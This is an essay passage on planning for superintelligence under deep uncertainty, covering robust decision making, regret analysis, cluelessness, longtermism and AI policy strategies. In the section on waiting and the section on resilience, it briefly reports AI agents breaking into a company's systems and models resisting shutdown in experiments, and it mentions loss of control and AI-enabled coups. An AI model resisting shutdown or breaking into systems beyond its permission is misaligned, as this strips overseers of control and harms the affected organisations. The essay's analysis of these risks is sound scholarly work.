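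A plan needs conditional predictions, but it can often do without forecasts, as the bridge example shows. The sceptic is therefore wrong if he means that useful planning needs forecasts. If he means only that it needs conditional predictions, he is right, but he must then show that we have none for the period after superintelligence. Popper's and Yampolskiy's arguments do not show this, because they concern forecasts of particular discoveries and decisions.

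Planners can also do without known probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated *risk*, where people can measure the chances, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot. A casino faces risk. It cannot predict the next spin of an American roulette wheel, but it knows that over a million spins it will keep about 5 cents of each dollar bet. Knight wrote that such risk does not prevent perfect planning. A firm launching an unfamiliar product faces uncertainty, because it has no record of thousands of similar launches to calculate its chances from.

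Knight used the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain profit. If everyone knew the outcomes of their decisions, or at least the odds, competition would push prices down to costs and leave no profit. In his theory, profit exists because business owners act where nobody can measure the odds. Many of their plans fail, but enough succeed to show that people can plan usefully under uncertainty. The comparison with superintelligence is imperfect, because an economy survives thousands of failed firms and other owners learn from them, while a civilisation that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt.

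Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, deal with a harder case that they call *deep uncertainty*. In this situation, analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- which model describes how the main forces behind the future interact
- how probable the different values of the important quantities are
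- how good or bad the different outcomes would be

Researchers disagree about whether better software would make progress towards superintelligence still faster, and their predicted dates for human-level AI differ by decades. They also disagree about values. For example, a future in which people merge with machines would fulfil Kurzweil's hopes but horrify many others.

### Robust decision making

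Lempert and colleagues propose changing the question. Instead of asking what the long-term future will bring, planners should ask which actions they can take now that are consistent with their long-term interests. They can then look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures even if it is best in none. The method has six steps:

1. List as wide a range of plausible futures as possible.
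2. List the available plans, including plans that change when new information arrives.
3. Use a computer to estimate how well each plan would do in each future.
4. Search for futures in which the most promising plan does badly.
5. Redesign the plan to deal with them, and search again.
6. When no redesign helps any further, work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

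Lempert and colleagues usually measure how badly a plan does by its *regret*:

regret = result of the best available plan in that future − result of the chosen plan in that future

A plan with zero regret is the one that people would have chosen if they had known which future was coming.

As a demonstration, they used a simple model of the world economy and environment to compare policies for the twenty-first century. They judged the results by four measures, because people might care about the whole world or only its richer half, and might give the environment more or less weight. No fixed policy was robust. They then tried policies with targets for cutting pollution, found that rigid targets did badly in some futures, and designed a policy called Safety Valve. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a climate policy of this kind, which ensures that countries cut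 emissions but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive.

Lempert and colleagues found that the Safety Valve policy had low regret in 2,227 of the 2,278 futures they sampled and high regret in the other 51. Nobody could say how probable those 51 were, but they calculated that each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures before a rival policy became the better choice. The 51 would then have a combined chance of almost 19%, compared with about 2% if all 2,278 futures were equally likely. A government could therefore choose between the two policies by judging whether the combined chance was above or below roughly 19%, without knowing the exact probability.

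Lempert and colleagues also asked a panel of RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat the policy. The panel proposed a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and later generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing familiar to us. None of these greatly weakened the case for Safety Valve, though the technological surprise roughly halved the factor of ten. The researchers wrote that with more time or a more flexible model, the panel would undoubtedly have found surprises that called the policy into question.

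### An example with three plans

A much smaller example shows why the choice may not need a precise forecast. Suppose a foundation wants to pay for research on controlling AI, and progress towards superintelligence may be slow or fast. Plan A trains young researchers for ten years, which works very well if progress is slow but achieves nothing if it is fast. Plan B spends all the money on urgent work with today's systems. Plan C does some of both and moves money from one to the other if certain signs appear. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better:

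| Plan | Payoff if slow | Payoff if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Plan C is best in neither future, but its largest regret is by far the smallest. It also does well on expected value. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected payoffs are

A: 10 − 10p
B: 4 + 4p
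C: 8 − p

C beats A when p is above about 0.22, and it beats B when p is below 0.80. Two people who put the chance of fast progress at 30% and 75% disagree a great deal about the future, but both should choose C.

Without C, the foundation would need a better forecast. A and B have the same expected payoff when p is about 0.43, so the foundation would choose A if it estimated p at 40% and B if it estimated 50%. Adding a flexible plan can therefore be worth more than improving the forecast. The example does not show that a flexible plan always exists or is always this good. If the foundation were almost certain that progress would be slow, it should still choose A.

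### When it is better to wait

The foundation could also keep its money until it learns whether progress is slow or fast. Robin Hanson has long argued for waiting. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he writes that people have usually needed to know a system in detail before they could control it, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year, a million dollars becomes about 4.3 million in thirty years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form. He allows for exceptions, such as an early choice that gives unusual leverage over later events.

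Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea. A government that is unsure how much a wild valley is worth can build on it later, but cannot restore the wilderness once it has built there. If it expects to learn more, it has an extra reason to preserve the valley for now.

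This value can be calculated from the payoffs in the example. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely, and the foundation could learn which was coming before it spent anything. It would choose A in the slow future and B in the fast one, for an average payoff of 9. If it had to choose between A and B immediately, its best expected payoff would be 6, so the information is worth 3. If C is also available, the foundation can expect 7.5 without the information, so the information is worth only 1.5.

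Irreversibility is a reason to wait when an action cannot be undone, but a reason not to wait when delay would do permanent damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it would protect may be irreversible. For example, money spent on research that turns out to be useless cannot be recovered, and it is too late to prepare for a superintelligence once it has arrived.

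The value of waiting also falls when the warning is short. Suppose news of slow progress always arrives in time, but news of fast progress arrives in time only with probability s. If it comes too late, the foundation gets nothing. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 5 + 4s, which is higher than plan C's 7.5 only if s is above about 63%. If the news of fast progress never comes in time, waiting gives 10 in the slow future and 0 in the fast one, the same as plan A.

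Hanson accepts that a sudden takeoff would change his conclusion, as the title of his Overcoming Bias post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* indicates. ("Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion in which one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than everything else.) But he thinks AI will probably advance as gradually as earlier technologies did. He expects to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of a September 2019 interview.

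A commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* asks how likely foom would have to be to justify early work. With the payoffs above and no useful warning, C beats waiting once the probability of foom reaches 22%. If the warning came in time in half of the fast futures, the threshold would rise to 40%. Different payoffs would give different thresholds, but early work can be worthwhile even if foom is less likely than not.

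The comment also raises the question of which signs should make people stop waiting if progress is gradual. Hanson's argument needs an answer to this question, because without one people can keep putting off the work. By 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company's systems, and models had resisted shutdown in experiments. These look like the concrete signs he expected. They support his view that problems become visible early, but they also weaken his case for waiting further. If AI progress has doubled in speed, a sign that would have come four years before superintelligence now comes only two years before it.

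### The sceptic's replies

One objection to applying this arithmetic to superintelligence is that the list of futures may be incomplete. Suppose there is a third future, which nobody has thought of, in which A and B each give 6 but C gives −50, perhaps because a hostile group takes over the system that moves the money. If slow and fast progress are otherwise equally likely, C is the best plan only if this third future has less than about a 2.6% chance. An unlisted future could therefore change which plan is best even if it was very unlikely.

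Supporters of the method admit the problem. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, recommended working out several credible scenarios instead of relying on one projection, but said that this "does not cover the space of all surprises". Lempert and colleagues think the method's greatest weakness is that the list of scenarios can be too narrow, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. They also describe a respected model of world development that assumes markets will allocate resources effectively throughout the century. None of the futures it generates includes a collapse of markets, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a policy would prevent one. Researchers who test plans for AI in a model where companies always keep control of their systems would have the same problem.

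But doing nothing may also fail in futures that nobody has imagined, so an incomplete list of futures doesn't show that the existing plans are worse than having none. It is a reason to look for more possible futures and to keep some resources uncommitted.

The sceptic can also object that the payoffs are predictions. Saying that C gives 7 if progress is fast means predicting what C would cause in a world with superintelligence, which he denies anyone can know. This is a better objection, because the method requires the payoffs.

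The payoff estimates can be rough, though. If slow and fast progress are equally likely, C remains the best plan as long as its payoff in the fast future is more than 4, so the estimate of 7 could be almost 3 too high. Larger errors matter, and the regret rule may not reveal them. If C really gave 5 and 4 instead of 8 and 7, its largest regret would be 5, still lower than A's 8 and B's 6. But no value of p would make C the best choice, because tossing a coin between A and B would give an average of 7 in the slow future, which is better than C, and 4 in the fast one, which is the same as C.

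The strength of this objection depends on what the plan is meant to affect. We have some grounds for predicting that an AI developer will correct more faults if it tests its systems for longer, but almost none for predicting how a particular inheritance law would work among minds that can copy themselves. A sceptic who rejects every conditional prediction about a world with superintelligence would also have to reject the prediction that people are more likely to survive if the machines' goals include human survival.

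Finally, there may be no tolerable plan. Regret cannot reveal this because it only compares plans with one another. If every available plan ends in human extinction in some future, they all have zero regret there, so that future does not affect which plan has the smallest maximum regret. A planner should therefore also check whether each result is acceptable in itself. Lempert and colleagues concede that planners rarely find a strategy that does well in every future by everyone's values, but they think planners should at least know which futures they are betting will not happen.

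If every plan on the list fails, the natural next step is to look for another, as Lempert and colleagues did when they designed Safety Valve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster in any future where somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, so the plan they would add is to prevent anyone from building it. That plan would also need conditional predictions about whether governments could enforce a ban and what people would give up under it.

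### Before, during and after the transition

The sceptic's argument applies only to the period after superintelligence arrives. Before then, people can experiment and correct their mistakes. A laboratory can test whether a method for detecting deception works on this year's models, and replace it if it fails. The date of superintelligence's arrival is uncertain, but people often plan around uncertain dates, as when they buy life insurance without knowing when they will die.

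The transition is harder to plan for, especially if it is short. A robust plan often works by changing when new information arrives, so somebody must have time to notice and respond. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge wrote that a hard takeoff would come with no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake, and that it was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". If it took 100 hours, a committee that met once a month would have about a one-in-seven chance of meeting during it. If the transition took years, Vinge thought there might be time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds.

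People plan for earthquakes and avalanches by strengthening buildings and closing dangerous slopes in advance, because they know they will have no time later. If a hard takeoff would be as sudden, people should decide beforehand who may shut a system down and what would justify doing so. These decisions still require conditional predictions, such as that a shutdown would work if someone ordered it. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers may use flexibility as an excuse for putting off hard choices. If the transition takes days, a response that takes months will come too late.

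The sceptic is right about detailed plans for the period after superintelligence arrives. Nobody in 2026 can usefully write a tax code for a society of superintelligent machines. But Lempert and colleagues see long-term planning as the more modest task of choosing near-term actions that shape the options of later generations. In their view, the useful horizon depends on how long the effects of today's actions last, and may extend well beyond the limit of accurate forecasting. If people can still change course after superintelligence arrives, they will know more than we do and can make the detailed plans themselves. If they can't, much may depend on the goals the machines were given, or acquired by accident, before people lost that ability. Either way, actions taken before the transition could have large effects after it, though some philosophers doubt that we can tell which of those effects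 would be good overall.

Vinge planned for a period he called unimaginable. In his 2007 talk, he recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as humanity's best hope of long-term survival. He added that settling space would probably also be important if the singularity happened, though "embedded in inconceivabilities".

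## Whether distant consequences can guide present choices

A settlement away from Earth, such as Vinge recommended, a law about AI, or a research grant could each affect people for thousands of years. Planners who look for robust plans assume they can say roughly whether such effects would be good or bad, but several philosophers doubt this. Much of the debate concerns *longtermism*, which *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by Tarsney, defines as the view that in most important choices, what we ought to do depends mainly on possible effects on the far future. The usual argument for it is that the future could be enormous. Even if people never leave Earth, they could survive for some 500 million years, so a tiny chance of improving all that time might outweigh almost anything we can do for people today. But this argument can guide our choices only if we can tell which acts would improve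 the future.

### Effects that nobody can trace

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, used this ignorance as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), he starts from acts that affect which people come to exist. Many important acts do this directly, and many trivial ones do it indirectly. Each has vast later consequences that nobody can trace, and its foreseeable consequences are tiny in comparison. If only consequences matter, we seem to have no idea what we ought to do.

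Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people, who then delay or hurry others by a few seconds. If one of those others conceives a child that day, a different sperm probably fertilises the egg, and a different child is born. The differences between what the two possible children would do over their lives almost certainly matter more than one safe crossing.

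Greaves doesn't think such effects fade, because each generation contains more people whose existence depends on the crossing. The effects also don't cancel out closely enough to ignore. Suppose the crossing has 10,000 independent effects, each as large as the benefit to the old lady and equally likely to be good or bad. Their sum will typically be about 80 times that benefit, for better or worse. The chance that helping her makes the world better overall is then only about 50.4%.

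Greaves still thinks we have a reason to help. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two acts, leaving only the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and does not consider it a real problem. A reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, likewise argues that high stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

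Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence either way. The principle gives inconsistent answers when the possibilities can be divided up in several ways. For example, extinction has a probability of 50% if the only alternative is survival, but 25% if survival is split into three versions. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in its general form, but she thinks some narrower version must be true, since otherwise we could not draw conclusions from medical trials. Her defence is convincing in the case of the old lady, because the paired stories differ only in which act begins them.

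### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves takes *complex* cluelessness more seriously. It arises when we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one act, other reasons to expect them to favour the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Evaluators calculate its value from the deaths of young children it prevents. But each child saved also adds to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children later, and lower child mortality changes how many children other parents have. These effects could be good if the world is underpopulated, but if it is overpopulated, they could be bad and larger than the benefit to the child. The arguments for overpopulation are not symmetrical with the arguments against it, so we have no basis for giving the two sides equal weight.

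Research that makes AI systems more obedient could prevent people from losing control of a powerful system. It could also make AI more profitable and speed up competition between companies, or give a dictator a more reliable tool.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities. Suppose a grant brings a certain benefit of 1 now, and its long-run effect is either +100, with probability q, or −100. Its expected value is

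1 + 100(2q − 1)

If q is exactly 50%, the expected value is 1. If we can say only that q lies between 45% and 55%, the expected value could be anything from −9 to +11. Under a permissive rule, an act is acceptable unless another act is better at every probability in the range, so we may either make the grant or refuse it. Andreas Mogensen applied this rule to charity in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). He concluded that someone who takes the depth of our uncertainty seriously will find it hard to justify the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

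Greaves is less sure how much the problem matters. People face the same conflict of reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most of them make a judgement and act on it. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a mistake there may be harder to undo than taking the wrong job. In its abstract, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

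### Outcomes nobody has conceived

Assigning even a range of probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. Philosophers call it *unawareness* when nobody has thought of some of the relevant outcomes. Tarsney gives new ideas and technologies as examples, and observes that today's most worrying threats to human survival were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness leaves people who want to impartially benefit everyone, present and future, without adequate reason to prefer one act to another.

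Outcomes that nobody has thought of cancel out in expectation only if they are equally likely to follow from either act. A donor in 1900 who paid for physics research made nuclear weapons slightly more likely, though she could not have thought of them, and she had no reason to think that a gift to an opera house would have done the same.

DiGiovanni's argument is hard to answer if we accept its premises, but it applies far beyond AI. If we must compare acts by their effects over all of history, we also cannot say that curing a disease is better than leaving it uncured. Most people are more confident that they should cure the disease than in any theory about summing consequences. They might conclude that at least some of their reasons to help sick people do not depend on such a sum.

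### The washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) gives three arguments that we cannot be justified in expecting anything we do now to have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead.

One objection to weighing distant consequences concerns infinity. If the universe lasts for ever, raising a hand may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so even a 0.1% chance of such a universe makes the expected value of every act undefined. Longtermists could stop counting effects when the stars burn out, on the grounds that nothing later is predictable. Schwitzgebel replies that if ignorance justifies that cut-off, it could also justify an earlier one. He is right, but this does not tell us how much earlier the cut-off should be.

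Schwitzgebel also argues that anyone can invent a story in which an apparently terrible act benefits the distant future. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into being more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel does not want a war, but he thinks we have no good way to show that this story is less plausible than one in which a donation to research on extinction helps people a billion years from now.

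We can still partly test the story. With his numbers, the war improves the odds only if the survivors and their descendants stay more careful for at least 5,000 years. That is about as long as people have had writing, and few lessons of early wars still guide governments. The story is therefore a poor argument for war, even if we cannot say what the best policy would be.

Schwitzgebel's remaining argument is that any good influence would become negligible. A donation can save lives in a billion years only if a long chain of events holds. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking every century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel also tries much more generous assumptions, in which humanity survives the next 10,000 years, becomes very secure, and then has only a 1% chance per million years of dying out or otherwise losing the benefit. The chance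 of keeping the benefit for a billion years is still only 0.004%.

On the same generous assumptions, however, 99% of the effect remains after a million years. The argument is therefore strong against plans for the year one billion, but its strength over thousands or millions of years depends on how often later events cancel the effects of our actions.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney builds his model around this rate of cancellation. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is public health work in poor countries, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The second is trying to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within a thousand years, for which he counts only the benefits after that period. He deliberately assumes that the money achieves very little. If everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for the thousand years, the chance of survival would rise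 by one percentage point, and $1 million buys a proportionate share of that work. The money therefore raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14, or 1 in 50 trillion.

If the money does make the difference, its effect lasts until some event cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived to take its place. Let k be the expected number of such events per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−kt). If people stay on Earth, the expected benefit is

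p × v × (1 − e^(−kT))/k

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, v is the number of healthy years lived on Earth each year (6 billion in the model) and T is 500 million years. Unless k is extremely small, this is close to pv/k, so halving the rate doubles the benefit.

The benefit grows much faster if people settle other stars, because the number of stars within reach increases roughly with the cube of time. Over much of the range, a rate ten times lower then makes the grant about ten thousand times as valuable. Tarsney's results, converted into healthy years, are:

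| Expected rate of cancelling events | Benefit if people stay on Earth | Benefit if people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| One per 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| One per 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| One per million years | 120 | 470 billion |
| One per 100 million years | 12,000 | 4.5 quadrillion |

The grant beats the 10,000 healthy years from public health if people settle the stars and cancelling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, the events must happen less often than about once in 83 million years, and Tarsney thinks the evolution of another intelligent species might be enough to exceed that rate. But the threshold depends heavily on his low estimate of what the money achieves. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much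 value as today, one cancelling event every 170 years would be rare enough.

Nobody knows the true rate of cancelling events, so Tarsney also averages over possible rates. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events happen at most once in a million years. These chances alone make the grant about 47 times as valuable as public health. But because the grant itself is so unlikely to matter, the donor is then relying on an outcome with a probability of about 2 × 10^−20.

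Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection that effects fade if we maximise expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits. If we do mind, the case for it may depend on plausible but unproven claims, such as that people will settle other stars. He also suggests that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions, which brings him fairly close to Schwitzgebel. His model does not rebut Mogensen's or DiGiovanni's arguments, because it assumes that probabilities are precise and that survival is good on average.

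### Extinction and permanent political orders

Schwitzgebel's 50% chance of failure per century seems reasonable for an effect that people must maintain, such as a reform or a charitable fund. But extinction is permanent without anyone maintaining it, so if an act prevents it in 2035, everyone born later owes their existence partly to that act. The people who prevent it only need to lower the probability of an event that could happen soon, which doesn't require forecasting the next thousand years.

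The benefit of preventing extinction lasts only as long as humanity would otherwise survive. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes Schwitzgebel's objection that humanity cannot last a million years if the risk of extinction is 1% per century. He is right, since the chance would be about 2 in 10^44, but humanity would still survive for another 10,000 years on average. Reducing the near-term chance of extinction by one in a thousand would therefore add about ten years of civilisation in expectation, or 80 billion years of human life with today's population.

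It is harder to say whether a political order could last as long. Tarsney expects effects on institutions and values to be easier to undo than extinction. Past regimes ended when rulers died, soldiers changed sides or rivals invaded. An order enforced by machines that do not age and can copy themselves exactly might be safe from all three. Schwitzgebel considers a world government that AI keeps in place for a billion years, and finds it less likely than the settlement of space. Such an order may not last for ever, because a rigid system might fail to deal with an unforeseen problem and creative descendants would be hard to bind to our values. Even a thousand years of tyranny, however, would do serious harm.

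The reply that appeals to lasting states, such as extinction or a permanent order, is much weaker if no such state is possible soon. If the decisive events are 500 years away, people living then will be far better placed to influence them. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive in the coming decades, and on whether it would make these outcomes more likely.

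### Whether such effects are good or bad

To know whether an act's effect is good or bad, we need to know whether the act makes a lasting state more likely and whether that state is good or bad. The first question is about the next few years or decades. Suppose research on obedient AI has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.2 points. If the chance of a good effect is only 45%, the research raises the risk by 0.1 points on average. A modest disagreement about the odds can therefore reverse the conclusion, but evidence can help to resolve it. Within a few years, we can observe whether companies use such research to make their systems safer or just to release them sooner, whereas we would have to wait centuries to see how bed nets affect the population.

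Judging whether a lasting state is good can be harder. Human extinction would be a loss to the future only if the lives it prevented would have been good on balance. Schwitzgebel suggests that if people are likely to destroy themselves violently within 10,000 years, and to ruin the planet for dolphins and other species in the process, it might be better for humanity to die out peacefully now. Yet he concedes that we could reasonably expect obliterating the Earth to make the next billion years much worse, so even by his standards we are not clueless about every act.

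Tarsney raises a related worry about his own model, which is that civilisations might move between good and bad conditions, so that the average value of their survival is close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. But the average could be far from zero without our knowing whether it was positive or negative. The worry is especially relevant to AI, because the model's target outcome is only that some intelligent civilisation survives, so a civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity might count as a success.

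A permanent tyranny is easier to judge. Few people would defend an order that most of its subjects wanted to leave but could not. We can try to prevent such an order without knowing which future would be best, because people who remain free can keep looking for it. This assumes that free people would generally choose better than a tyrant, which seems likely but is not certain.

### Precautions for people now alive

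Many precautions can be justified without appealing to the distant future. Schwitzgebel accepts much of the advice of Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, and objects only to justifying it by effects a million years away. He thinks AI risk deserves attention for the sake of our grandchildren. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that longtermism probably holds for a philanthropist who can support any cause, but thinks it holds much less often for other choices. A safety engineer or a regulator may therefore need other reasons for taking precautions, such as the benefits to people alive today.

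About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1-in-10,000 reduction in the chance that they all die would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Tarsney uses a cost of about $3,000 per life saved for one of the most effective health programmes. At that price, the reduction would be worth $2.4 billion, even if we gave no weight to future generations.

The cost of such a reduction is very uncertain. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or $1,250 per life, which is cheaper than the health programme. He also cites figures for extinction caused by biotechnology, which imply a cost of between about $156,000 and $2 billion per life. US agencies often value the prevention of one death at around $10 million, so a government might accept the lower figure but not the higher one. These estimates cover about a century, and many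 of the victims would be people not yet born, whereas most of the victims are already alive if the danger from AI comes within twenty years.

Duties to present people also do not depend only on such sums. A company that exposes people to a serious danger without their consent owes them precautions, just as a doctor owes a patient treatment without first working out what the patient's descendants will do. Greaves points out that cluelessness affects any moral theory that gives weight to consequences, so someone with such duties may still wonder about the distant effects. But not knowing those effects does not cancel the duties.

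Concern for present people does not support every precaution, because delaying AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of everyone alive. By this count, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. People will disagree about whether a delay would do that, but their disagreement is about the coming decades.

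The interests of people alive today also give little reason to prevent harms that would begin after they die. If an AI system would leave everyone comfortable for a century and then make it impossible for later generations to govern themselves, almost nobody now alive would suffer from it. Objecting to such a system requires caring about people who do not yet exist, but only those who will live in the next few centuries.

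## Plans made for advanced AI under this uncertainty

People who agree that AI calls for precautions still have to decide when to take them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology-policy researcher David Collingridge explained why this is hard. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they cannot foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

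Writers on technology call this Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. This is close to the robust planning of Lempert and colleagues. AI may leave less time for correction than cars did, especially if it speeds up its own development.

Researchers, companies and governments have tried to deal with the dilemma in four ways:

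| Plan | What planners must predict | How they learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance preparation | Which problems will leave no time to prepare later | By studying problems before they arrive | They prepare for the wrong problems |
| Resilience | That society will have time to recover from harm | From everyday use and from accidents | The first serious harm is irreversible |
| Conditional commitment | Which measurable ability will appear before the harm | By testing each new model | The tests miss the danger, or the company changes the rule |
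| Slowing development | That extra time will reduce the danger | From research during the delay | Rivals carry on, or nobody uses the time well |

### Preparing before the problems arrive

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They expect about a century of progress in a decade even without the kind of explosion Good described, once AI can do much of the work of human researchers. They expect this even if AI does not improve its own software, companies stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

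If events moved ten times faster, governments would not speed up to match. In the seventeen years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, governments learned something about living with nuclear weapons. At that faster pace, they would have had about 20 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for developments that force important and hard-to-reverse decisions. Their list includes new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources beyond Earth, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration, as well as opportunities such as better ways for groups to make decisions.

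MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI systems, even though such systems may be much better than we are at designing treaties or vaccines. A task cannot wait if the trouble will come before AI can help, or if the chance to act will have passed by then. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is the clearest case, because a group that succeeded would control the AI systems that were supposed to solve the problem. Rules for sharing resources in space are another case, because countries might accept a fair division while none of them knows who will get there first, but the winner would have little reason to agree to one afterwards.

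People preparing for advanced AI do not need to know when it will arrive, but they need to know roughly what will happen. Forecasters have been worse at predicting how society will react to AI than at predicting AI itself. A treaty on space resources written in 2026 might leave out parties that later turn out to matter, or make a bad rule permanent. The safest preparations are therefore those useful for many different problems, such as training officials who understand AI or deciding in advance who may order a system to be shut down.

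### Making society more resilient

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) start from a very different expectation, that AI will probably change society about as gradually as earlier technologies did. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan says that its transformative effects will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to be certain, and they offer predictions that would help show whether they are right.

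Their main answer to catastrophic risk is *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody prevented. A hospital with good backups can go on treating patients after a cyberattack, even if nobody predicted whether the attacker would be a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system that had escaped its developer.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic policies that assume superintelligence will be hard to control, because they think such policies would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a government might allow only a few approved companies to build powerful models. Everyone would then depend on the same few systems, so a single flaw could do damage everywhere, and a few companies would hold a great deal of power. As a review in Jotwell points out, this argument does not apply to laws about harms that AI already causes, such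 as deepfakes.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI gave a similar reason for learning as it went along. It found planning in isolation hard because "most expert predictions have been wrong so far". It proposed releasing weaker systems first and learning from them, so that people would have more than one chance to get things right. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports this approach, since the damage was small and companies changed their practices afterwards. But the attack came from agents in a test, so society had not gradually become familiar with them through ordinary use.

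Resilience requires fewer predictions than advance preparation, but it works only if people survive the first serious failure and remain free to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse would say that nobody can count on either. A country can restore its computers after an attack, but it may never recover from a coup by a group whose machines let it rule without the cooperation of soldiers or officials. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that centralising control of AI to prevent such a coup might give some group the power to carry one out. Both worries are reasonable, and which should guide policy depends largely on how soon AI could make such a coup possible.

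The two sides can still agree on many measures. Better detection of new diseases and more secure software would be worth having whether dangerous inventions arrive over ten years or a hundred. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects wouldn't make AI a normal technology, since the effects may be gradual only at first. But it accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because defenders can't safely slow down while attackers get stronger.

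Both sides also have reason to want better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, and MacAskill and Moorhouse need early warning of the challenges they describe. Dario Amodei, whom Lawfare quotes on planning without confident predictions, adds that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to also find evidence that danger is absent. The two sides disagree about measures that would do harm if they turned out to be unnecessary, such as restricting who may build a model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

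### Commitments that a measurement triggers

A company can put off a costly decision and still bind itself in advance. For instance, it might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has tested certain safeguards. Nobody then has to predict when a model will reach that level. But the company has to choose an ability that tests will detect before it does harm, and has to keep the promise when doing so becomes expensive.

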